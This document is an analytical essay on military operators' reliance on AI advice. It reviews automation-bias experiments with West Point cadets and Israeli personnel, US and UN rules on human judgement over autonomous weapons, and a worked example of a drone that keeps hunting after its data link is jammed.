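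The measure of AI background was also rather loose. It combined a two-question quiz with participants' familiarity with AI and their experience of it, including everyday products such as translation apps. Using a translation app does not teach people when a vehicle classifier fails. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so most of those at the top of the scale must have got there largely through familiarity and experience.

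Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect such personnel to do the task differently from the public. A repeat of the experiment at West Point tested that assumption.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take the survey, and 236 completed it. The reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

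Participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, they could still work out the answer from what they saw. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. The survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and others as still being tested and trained.

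The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not have led anyone into an error. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random, so leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. They are the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong. The estimate for cadets is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, but the whole interval lies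 below the civilians' interval of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The practice scores suggest another explanation, that the cadets could do the task. Each round had only two possible answers, so the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has less reason to follow an algorithm that labels it an enemy.

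Some civilians may also have been clicking without much thought. A person who picks both answers at random will switch from a right answer to a wrong one in a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, and the researchers would count each switch as automation bias. If a third of the civilians did this, they would have contributed about eight of the 18 percentage points. The model's adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill or attention.

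The two groups also took the survey three years apart, and chatbots became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's tail doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but the experiment is about the second, which depends on people's willingness to take advice from an algorithm. That willingness could well have changed between 2022 and 2025, and repeating the civilian survey in 2025 would have shown whether it had. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the published model does not adjust for country.

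The curve from the earlier survey did not reappear. Once the statistical model accounted for who was at West Point, people's AI background made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice. This is weak evidence against the curve, because the model had a single term for AI background, which could capture a steady rise or fall but would probably miss a hump in the middle.

### What the adviser's description changed

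Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. For civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group.

The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, about twice the 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The comparison between the two descriptions is probably more reliable than the percentages.

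Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since people should rely more on a system that has passed more tests. That would usually be sensible outside an experiment, but this design made every kind of adviser equally likely to be right. The well-tested adviser was no better than the other, and neither was better than a coin toss. Participants had no way to know this, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that had no connection with the advice they were getting.

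If a supplier puts the words "extensively tested" beside a target recommendation on a command screen, the label may likewise have the most influence on officers who pay the most attention to evidence about testing. The survey's wording included "under these conditions", but a real label might refer to tests in another country, at another time of year, against vehicles that nobody was trying to hide.

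The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, and also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. The two groups scored almost the same on a combined index of trust, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1, so the index alone would not have predicted a difference in their behavior.

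### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice. They also report that cadets showed it in 44.4 per cent of the easier AI rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. If so, armed forces should worry more about officers rejecting correct advice than about automation bias.

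The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported total of 516 suggests that all the easier rounds with AI advice were included. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there should have been about 520 such rounds. Random advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them, or 260.

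The 44.4 per cent therefore probably includes rounds in which the AI was right and agreed with the cadet. If the researchers counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, a cadet who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would have been counted as showing algorithm aversion, despite having rejected nothing. This is an inference from the counts, which the appendix neither confirms nor rules out.

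By a rough calculation, the advice would have been correct in 258 of the 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, the AI's advice would have matched them in about 199 of those rounds and corrected a mistake in only 59. The paper reports 229 cases of aversion, which can't all have come from those 59 rounds.

Subtracting the 199 agreements from the 229 leaves about 30 real rejections out of 59 useful corrections, or roughly half. That estimate is fragile, because if ten more or ten fewer of the 516 rounds had correct advice, it would be about a third or two-thirds. The cadets may still have rejected a lot of good advice, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much, or whether they did any worse than the civilians.

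Even when a participant does reject the advice, the reason may not be distrust of software. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from ordinary confidence in one's first answer. They could remove most of the doubt by publishing separate results for rounds in which the adviser agreed and rounds in which it disagreed.

Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of accuracy because participants couldn't check the advice against what they saw. Those rounds may be closer to military work, since operators usually want advice when their information is incomplete. Following a well-tested adviser in such rounds would be reasonable, even when its advice was wrong. An experiment on these cases would need an adviser with a known record, so that researchers could compare how much people relied on it with how much its record justified.

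### Israeli personnel and a copy of targeting software

Few of the West Point cadets are likely to have chosen a bombing target. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examines decisions closer to those described in Gaza and Iran. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then tested how it affected decisions about strikes.

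The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* compares how participants judge intelligence about a target when it comes from AI or from human analysts. If they defer to AI, they should approve more strikes based on its intelligence than on the analysts'.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

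This evidence is valuable because legal and ethical writing about targeting software often assumes that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. The result also differs from the West Point one, where the source of the advice hardly mattered. The most likely reason is that the stakes were different. The Israeli participants read about civilians who would be killed or injured, whereas the West Point survey described no victims of a wrong answer about an aircraft. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, so they had less need to decide whom to believe.

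Officers who prefer human intelligence can still rely too much on AI. In a hypothetical case, the evidence justifies 40 of 100 proposed strikes, and officers approve 70 when an analyst proposes them and 55 when software does. They follow the software less often than the analyst, but still approve 15 more of its strikes than the evidence justifies. An experimenter who compared only the two approval rates would report algorithm aversion. To detect overreliance on either source, the experimenter has to know which strikes the evidence justifies.

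Soldiers may also be right to demand more from software than from an analyst, who can answer questions, name the source of a report and take some of the blame for a mistake. A soldier who trusts the analyst more for these reasons is mistaken only if the software is at least as reliable in that kind of case.

The finding on explanations has a similar problem. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of recommendations. In the invented case, extra detail could remove the aversion by raising approvals of the software's targets from 55 to 70, which would add 15 unjustified strikes, or by lowering approvals of the analyst's targets from 70 to 55, which would prevent 15. Helping people tell good targets from bad ones would be the best reason to put explanations on a real screen, but neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary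 reports whether they did so.

The kind of explanation also matters, because a soldier can assess source data directly, such as where a report came from, but has to trust the model a second time to accept an account of its reasoning. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the scenarios in the second experiment showed three points of source data. If the detail was mostly source data, the result supports showing people the evidence behind a target, which would also help when the recommendation comes from an analyst. The result would be less relevant to software that can only highlight the part of an image that influenced it.

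The same reader reports that approvals were more common among men, conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If these second-hand details are right, some officers are more likely than others to approve the same recommendation on the same screen, and the software does not explain the difference.

### Reluctance and the number of targets

The Israeli results seem to conflict with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, which Fortune (2024) could not verify and which Kahn and colleagues think were probably mistaken. The results and the reports could both be accurate, because participants in an experiment judge only a few strikes, know that researchers will see their answers and have no queue of further targets. An officer with a list of thousands of names may approve one quickly, even without trusting the software, because the unit expects the officer to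 get through the list.

Shereshevsky thinks the larger risk lies in the number of targets. In his illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved 80 per cent of the analysts' targets and only 50 per cent of the AI system's, they would carry out 80 strikes on the analysts' targets and 9,125 on the AI system's. Their greater wariness of the AI system would do little to limit the bombing.

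His argument is theoretical. An army may not have the aircraft or ammunition for 9,125 strikes, and some commanders would raise their standards as the list grew. But it shows why approval rates from an experiment are a poor guide to how software affects a war, because they measure the response to one recommendation, while the software also changes the number of recommendations.

### What senior officers say they would trust

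In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, used a conjoint experiment to study which features of a military AI system make officers trust it. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one separately.

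He ran the survey in October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. In an account for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reported that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. Collecting several ratings from each officer makes the averages steadier, but he acknowledges that the volunteers aren't representative of the armed forces.

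Precision had one of the clearest effects on officers' trust. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems, 0.62 for substantially precise ones and 0.70 for the most precise. On the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint, trust rose from about 3.4 to 3.8. Officers also trusted AI more when it collected intelligence or protected troops than when it carried out strikes. Some human control and oversight under international rules also raised their trust.

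Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, and their comments support him. Their average ratings were a little more favourable than "sceptical" suggests, since even moderately precise systems scored above the midpoint. The officers seem to have been willing to trust AI under certain conditions, which they could state.

It can be hard to check whether a system meets an officer's conditions. One officer wanted strike systems without an accountable human to have "precision above 95% accuracy". This is a demanding standard if it means that 95 per cent of the targets the system marks are real. But a supplier could also truthfully claim 95 per cent accuracy for the launcher detector described earlier, even though most of its marks were wrong.

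Each description also told officers the outcomes of using the technology, such as the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, which no commander knows in advance. One officer objected to a system that could kill between 1,000 and 2,000 civilians to save no more than two soldiers, which is a judgement about whether the results were acceptable. In an operation, a commander has to decide whether to trust a system before the results are known, using a recommendation and an estimate that may be wrong.

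Lushenko presents the journal article as evidence about strategic decisions, in which leaders choose whether and how to use force. But in the scenario, officers considered a new technology that Army forces had adopted in a large war, on a platform on the ground, in the air or in space. Their answers seem a better guide to which weapons the officers would want to adopt than to how they would treat an AI's advice in a crisis meeting.

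In November 2023 he extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission.

The ROTC survey doesn't necessarily conflict with the West Point results, because the two compared cadets with different groups. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of their own age, while the ROTC cadets expressed more trust than officers 15 or more years older. The age difference in the ROTC survey is a good reason not to assume that results from cadets apply to the people who command units now. Kahn and colleagues themselves call for experiments on non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their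 careers.

### From a survey to a command post

Surveys are good at isolating one influence. This survey assigned the "well tested" description at random, so the cadets who saw it were otherwise much like those who didn't, and the wording is a credible cause of the difference in their answers. Observers in a real headquarters could rarely isolate the effect of that description, because a well-tested system would also have better sensors and more experienced users.

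The result is hard to apply to a person in the tenth hour of a shift. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong half the time. No armed force would knowingly field software that bad, and users of good software face a different problem. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may stop opening the images. A 12-minute survey with ten rounds is too short for that habit to form.

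Participants also decided alone. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the captain heard about the supposed descent from people he trusted, and hardly anyone in the chain checked the display again. In a command post, a junior officer who doubts a recommendation may have to say so in front of a superior who has already accepted it. Standing orders can have an even stronger effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that if personnel are well calibrated but procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. They suggest studying this through laboratory experiments on teams.

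Fear and responsibility are harder to reproduce in an experiment, and it isn't obvious whether they make soldiers more or less likely to follow AI advice. A soldier who believes a missile is coming may accept a warning they would question in a survey. Someone who expects an investigation after a bad strike may refuse a recommendation that looked fine in an exercise. The Israeli finding about collateral damage suggests that even imagined consequences make people more careful with software, but the imagined danger was to civilians, not to the person deciding.

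A more realistic test could be an exercise lasting a full shift. Officers would work through a long list of recommendations from the software they use on the job, most of them sound but a few with errors the organisers had planted. Some officers would get the same recommendations under an analyst's name. The organisers would record which images and reports each officer opened. They could then measure accuracy as well as approval, and see whether an explanation led anyone to look at the evidence.

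The exercise should also include some errors that the software doesn't flag. The West Point experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Yet if the officials' account of the Minab strike is right, staff relied on the absence of a warning about old intelligence. The organisers could test for this by putting one building on the target list with an out-of-date record and no alert, then counting how many officers ask for a recent photograph.

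## How much an operator must understand: the rules and the dispute

Experiments can show when officers follow bad advice, but they can't settle how much an officer ought to understand before using a weapon. In their rules, governments mostly ask that operators and commanders know what a weapon can do and when it fails. They say much less about whether the operator needs to know why the weapon picked a particular target, and people who work on these weapons disagree about that.

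### The US directive and the Political Declaration

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons whether engineers wrote the software or trained it. The first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The interface had to give them "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

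The Department of Defense's 2023 revision of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds an example of an understandable interface, one that shows which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. It also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), who annotated the revision for a Washington think tank, marks this wording as new and connects it with the spread of deep neural networks since 2012.

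"Relevant personnel" need not include the operator. An engineer who can explain a weapon's behaviour at a test range might satisfy the clause, even if the person who launches the weapon sees only its status. The Department of Defense also ties the requirement to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do little harm might need little transparency. The clause on interfaces covers the operator, but a panel reading "system selects target, operator may abort" would seem to meet it without explaining the selection.

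The directive also covers training. The 2012 version required the armed services to make sure that operators and commanders understood how a weapon's autonomy worked and what its limits were in realistic conditions, including enemy action.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It asks states to train the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, including commanders who never operate it themselves. They should understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

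Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving this phrase ambiguous. A flexible standard has some merit, because a ship's defence against missiles allows less time for judgement than a planned strike on a bridge. But the flexibility makes it hard to prove that any particular design falls short.

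CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a revision may already have replaced the 2023 wording. In a letter to the secretary, the US senator Gallego (2026) worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' judgement.

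### The UN text, from December 2025 to November 2026

A UN group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters.

The draft called for states to test these weapons and to train operators and others in the chain of command, so that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and likely effects. It also called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. A July 2026 draft set stricter requirements for the weapons themselves. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph required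 predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

On 3 September the group's chair presented softer wording. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that understanding is "difficult to ensure" and that the new wording would instead ensure that "it can be understood". The older standard would have required a government to find out what its soldiers knew, perhaps by testing them before they deployed, whereas a clear manual could satisfy the new one even if nobody read it.

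The group adopted its final report overnight on 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch does not list training or interfaces among the cuts.

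States already disagree about what the remaining wording means. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey states that "control" does not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the group reached consensus without agreement.

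In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The wording on operators' understanding could therefore return.

| Text | Whose understanding | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, interface clause | Trained operators | The display, the weapon's status and, since 2023, who does what |
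| US directive, technology clause (2023) | "Relevant personnel" | The technologies and data sources |
| US directive, training clause (2012) | Operators and commanders | How the autonomy works, and its limits in realistic conditions |
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Operators and the chain of command | Capabilities, limitations and likely effects |

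None of these texts clearly entitles an operator to know why a weapon chose a particular target.

### The case for showing status, reasons and limits

An operator with an abort button needs some way to tell when to press it. Suppose an armed drone leaves the road it is supposed to search. If it is following a real target, the operator should let it continue, but if it is drifting because its navigation has failed, the operator should call it back. The drone's status, such as its position on a map, looks the same in both cases, so the operator also needs to know why it turned. The operator needs to know the drone's limits too, because even a drone following a real target may be heading into fog, where its classifier does badly.

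On this view, an operator who lacks such information has only formal control. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. The coalition's *Box IV* (2026) urges states to turn the draft's section on testing and training into binding law.

Changes in US doctrine strengthen this case. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The principles envisage a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who starts an attack has had to form some view of the target, whereas a person monitoring the AI may have to form one from the screen. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in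 the loop for critical operational decisions, but that assurance does not specify what a monitor should look for.

The best objection to this view is that it requires too much of a display. Reading reasons takes time, and the reason a learned system gives may not be the real one. The Israeli experiments also left open whether explanations helped soldiers tell good targets from bad. This objection is strong against generated reasons but weak against information about a system's status and limits. "Position uncertain by 400 metres" is quick to read, engineers can test whether it is true, and it would give the drone's operator most of what they need to know.

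### The case for reliability and practice

The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that explanations serve designers and testers more than users, who need reliable systems and practice with them. Suppose an explanation shows that a classifier recognises rocket launchers partly by the heat of their engines. A tester can then try it on tractors with hot engines, find that it mislabels a third of them, and send it back for more training. An operator who reads the same explanation during an attack can only accept or reject one label, and probably doesn't know how hot a tractor's engine gets.

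People also use a lot of equipment well without understanding how it works. Few soldiers who fire guided missiles can describe the seeker, and F-16 pilots rely on automatic ground avoidance without knowing its calculations. Practice can teach people when to rely on such equipment faster than explanations can. A user who has seen a classifier fail at dusk 20 times will be wary of it at dusk without needing an explanation.

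However, practice teaches people only if they find out when they were wrong. A targeting operator who never finds out will become more confident without becoming more accurate. Exercises with known answers would solve much of this problem. Operators would also need to practise again after each major software update.

A claim that a weapon is reliable is also incomplete unless it states the conditions, and someone has to notice if the conditions when the weapon is used differ from those in the tests. Wood's argument works well against making operators study a model's reasoning, but it doesn't excuse them from learning the weapon's limits, which the training rules already require them to know.

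### The case for control before launch

An essay on designing lethal decisions, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the last person in the chain has too little time and information to correct errors. It concludes that control has to come earlier, through design, testing and the limits a commander sets.

If one operator supervises 12 weapons and each sends an approval request every two minutes, the operator receives one every ten seconds on average. By the time a request arrives, other people have decided what counts as a target, which pictures to train on, how high the classifier's confidence score must be and where the weapon may fly. The operator can veto a result but can't change any of those decisions. If the weapon is set to search for the wrong kind of vehicle, an operator who rejects one bad target will soon be shown another.

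The December 2025 UN draft contains several early controls of this kind. States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake on its own. They would also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning while in use.

The ICRC wants to further restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but returns to civilian use before the strike. Under the restriction, the bus would not be a target, so nobody would have to work out at the last moment who is on it.

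The main weakness of early control is that planners can't foresee everything. A commander may approve a mission in an empty valley at noon, and refugees may arrive at two o'clock. Only someone with current information can respond. People at the end of the chain also make mistakes, as the title of Ramos's (2026) case for human judgement, *We Shot the Wrong People*, acknowledges, but someone still needs to notice the refugees. That person should have a few decisions they have time to make, such as whether to cancel the mission, rather than a request every ten seconds.

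Early control also depends on institutions that may rush. A government that relies on testing to keep a weapon safe weakens that control if it shortens the tests, so Gallego's concern about compressed testing applies here. The UN group's decision to drop design and development from its text is also a problem for this view, which would place much of the control at those stages.

### Approving an output without knowing its aim

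In 2026 the neuroscientist Uri Maoz objected that a person can approve a system's output without knowing what goal the system is pursuing. This objection applies to all three positions.

Suppose developers train software to find enemy air-defence radars, and reward it in simulation whenever an attack stops a radar from transmitting. They want it to attack only military radars, but if the simulation contains no civilian ones, the software could score just as well by attacking any source of a strong radar signal. An operator who sees it recommend six military radars would be right to approve all six. But those approvals would give the operator no evidence about whether the software had learned to attack only military radars or any strong radar source, and its seventh recommendation might be a weather radar at a civilian airport.

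An explanation might not help either, because "Strong radar signal at this position" would be true and would fit both aims. Practice would reveal the difference only if a tester thought to include a weather radar in an exercise.

Commanders can't read their soldiers' minds either, and they manage with training, orders and a record of conduct. But people also share a great deal of background. A lieutenant sent to destroy air-defence radars knows without being told that an airport's weather radar isn't a target. A commander can't assume that learned software has picked up the same exception.

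Another reply to Maoz's objection is that many weapons have too narrow a task for hidden aims to matter much. A classifier that labels vehicles doesn't plan, and its faults are ordinary recognition errors. The objection is more serious for software that chooses how to reach a goal, such as a planner that draws up a series of strikes. For those systems, the practical response is to test cases in which the intended aim and a likely substitute lead to different actions, and then to limit the weapon so that a wrong aim can do less harm. For example, someone could exclude the airport from the search area without learning which aim the software had.

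### A weapon that keeps hunting after its link fails

An invented case makes the disagreement easier to judge. A commander authorises a small flying weapon with one warhead to spend 40 minutes hunting for lorry-mounted air-defence radars in a valley. Machine-learning software identifies vehicles in the weapon's camera feed. An operator watches the video and can call off an attack. Twelve minutes after launch, jamming cuts the data link, and the weapon continues on its own for the remaining 28 minutes.

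Everyone involved first has to know whether the weapon will continue. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications, but that rule did not cover weapons classed as autonomous. The label can be misleading. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons can operate fully autonomously. What such a weapon does in the 13th minute may depend on a setting that someone chose before launch.

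The weapon's legal classification doesn't change either, even though the jamming removes all of the operator's control. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so this one was already "autonomous" before the jamming.

The argument for showing the operator more works well for the first 12 minutes. If the operator sees that the weapon has marked two milk lorries as radars, they can abort the mission. Seeing the signal strength fall would also help, because the operator would know they may soon lose the chance to abort. After the link fails, an explanation is no use because the operator can't receive it or act on it.

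From then on, the risk depends on decisions people have already made. Suppose the weapon examines ten vehicles a minute, no real radar is present, and the software mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 500 for a radar. If *f* is that error rate and *n* is the number of vehicles, the chance that it attacks a wrong one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Error rate | 28 minutes alone (280 vehicles) | 5 minutes alone (50 vehicles) |
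|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 43% | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 1% |

A commander who makes the weapon stop five minutes after it loses its link reduces the risk about as much as the engineers could by making the software ten times as accurate at telling ordinary vehicles from radars, but the weapon will also miss more real radars. If it is market day and the weapon passes twice as many vehicles, the 43 per cent risk rises to 67 per cent. The tester can't know about the market and the commander can't measure the error rate, so each needs information from the other before launch.

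The calculation treats every error as independent. If the software always mistakes one local type of lorry for a radar, the commander can learn very little from the average error rate, because the risk depends on whether anyone in the valley drives one of those lorries.

To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 500, a tester needs about 1,500 ordinary vehicles in a row without a mistake. For a rate below one in 5,000, the tester needs about 15,000. The vehicles must also resemble those in the valley, which is a good argument for the realistic and variable testing that the ICRC wanted the UN text to keep.

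The test also has to include the jamming. A jammer that cuts the data link may also disrupt satellite navigation, and a weapon needs an accurate position to stay inside its permitted area. If its position estimate drifts by 50 metres a minute, after 28 minutes it could be 1.4 kilometres outside the boundary without detecting the error. A commander who has drawn the boundary one kilometre from a village needs to know beforehand how far the weapon could stray.

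The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists degraded communications and failures of human-machine interaction among the things that can make these weapons fail. Degraded communications could easily cause a failure of interaction, because a frozen video picture can look live, much as old IFF replies stayed on the screens of the *Gettysburg*. The display should show when the link failed and how much time has passed since.

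| | Before launch | While the link works | After it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the weapon will do without a link, and how the screen marks the loss | Its status, the vehicle it is considering and the strength of the signal | Its last position, the time it has left and whether it had chosen a target |
| Commander | Its error rate in similar conditions, its possible drift, and the traffic expected | Any movement of civilians or friendly troops into the valley | Where it could still be, and until when |
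| Tester | How it behaves with link and navigation jammed, among similar vehicles and civilian radars | Nothing that can't wait | What it attacked, with the recordings |

In this case, control before launch matters most, because it is the only kind that still works in the 13th minute. The other two arguments still matter, though. The commander needs the tester's figures to set a sensible time limit, and those figures come from the reliability work that Wood would put first. The operator also needs a good display for the first 12 minutes.

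After losing control of the weapon, the operator can't recall it but can still tell the commander that it is flying and roughly where. The commander can then keep a friendly convoy out of the valley for 28 minutes, or stop the launch of a second weapon into the same jamming. Both need to know that the link has failed and how long the weapon will keep flying without it, but they don't need to know how the software recognises a radar.
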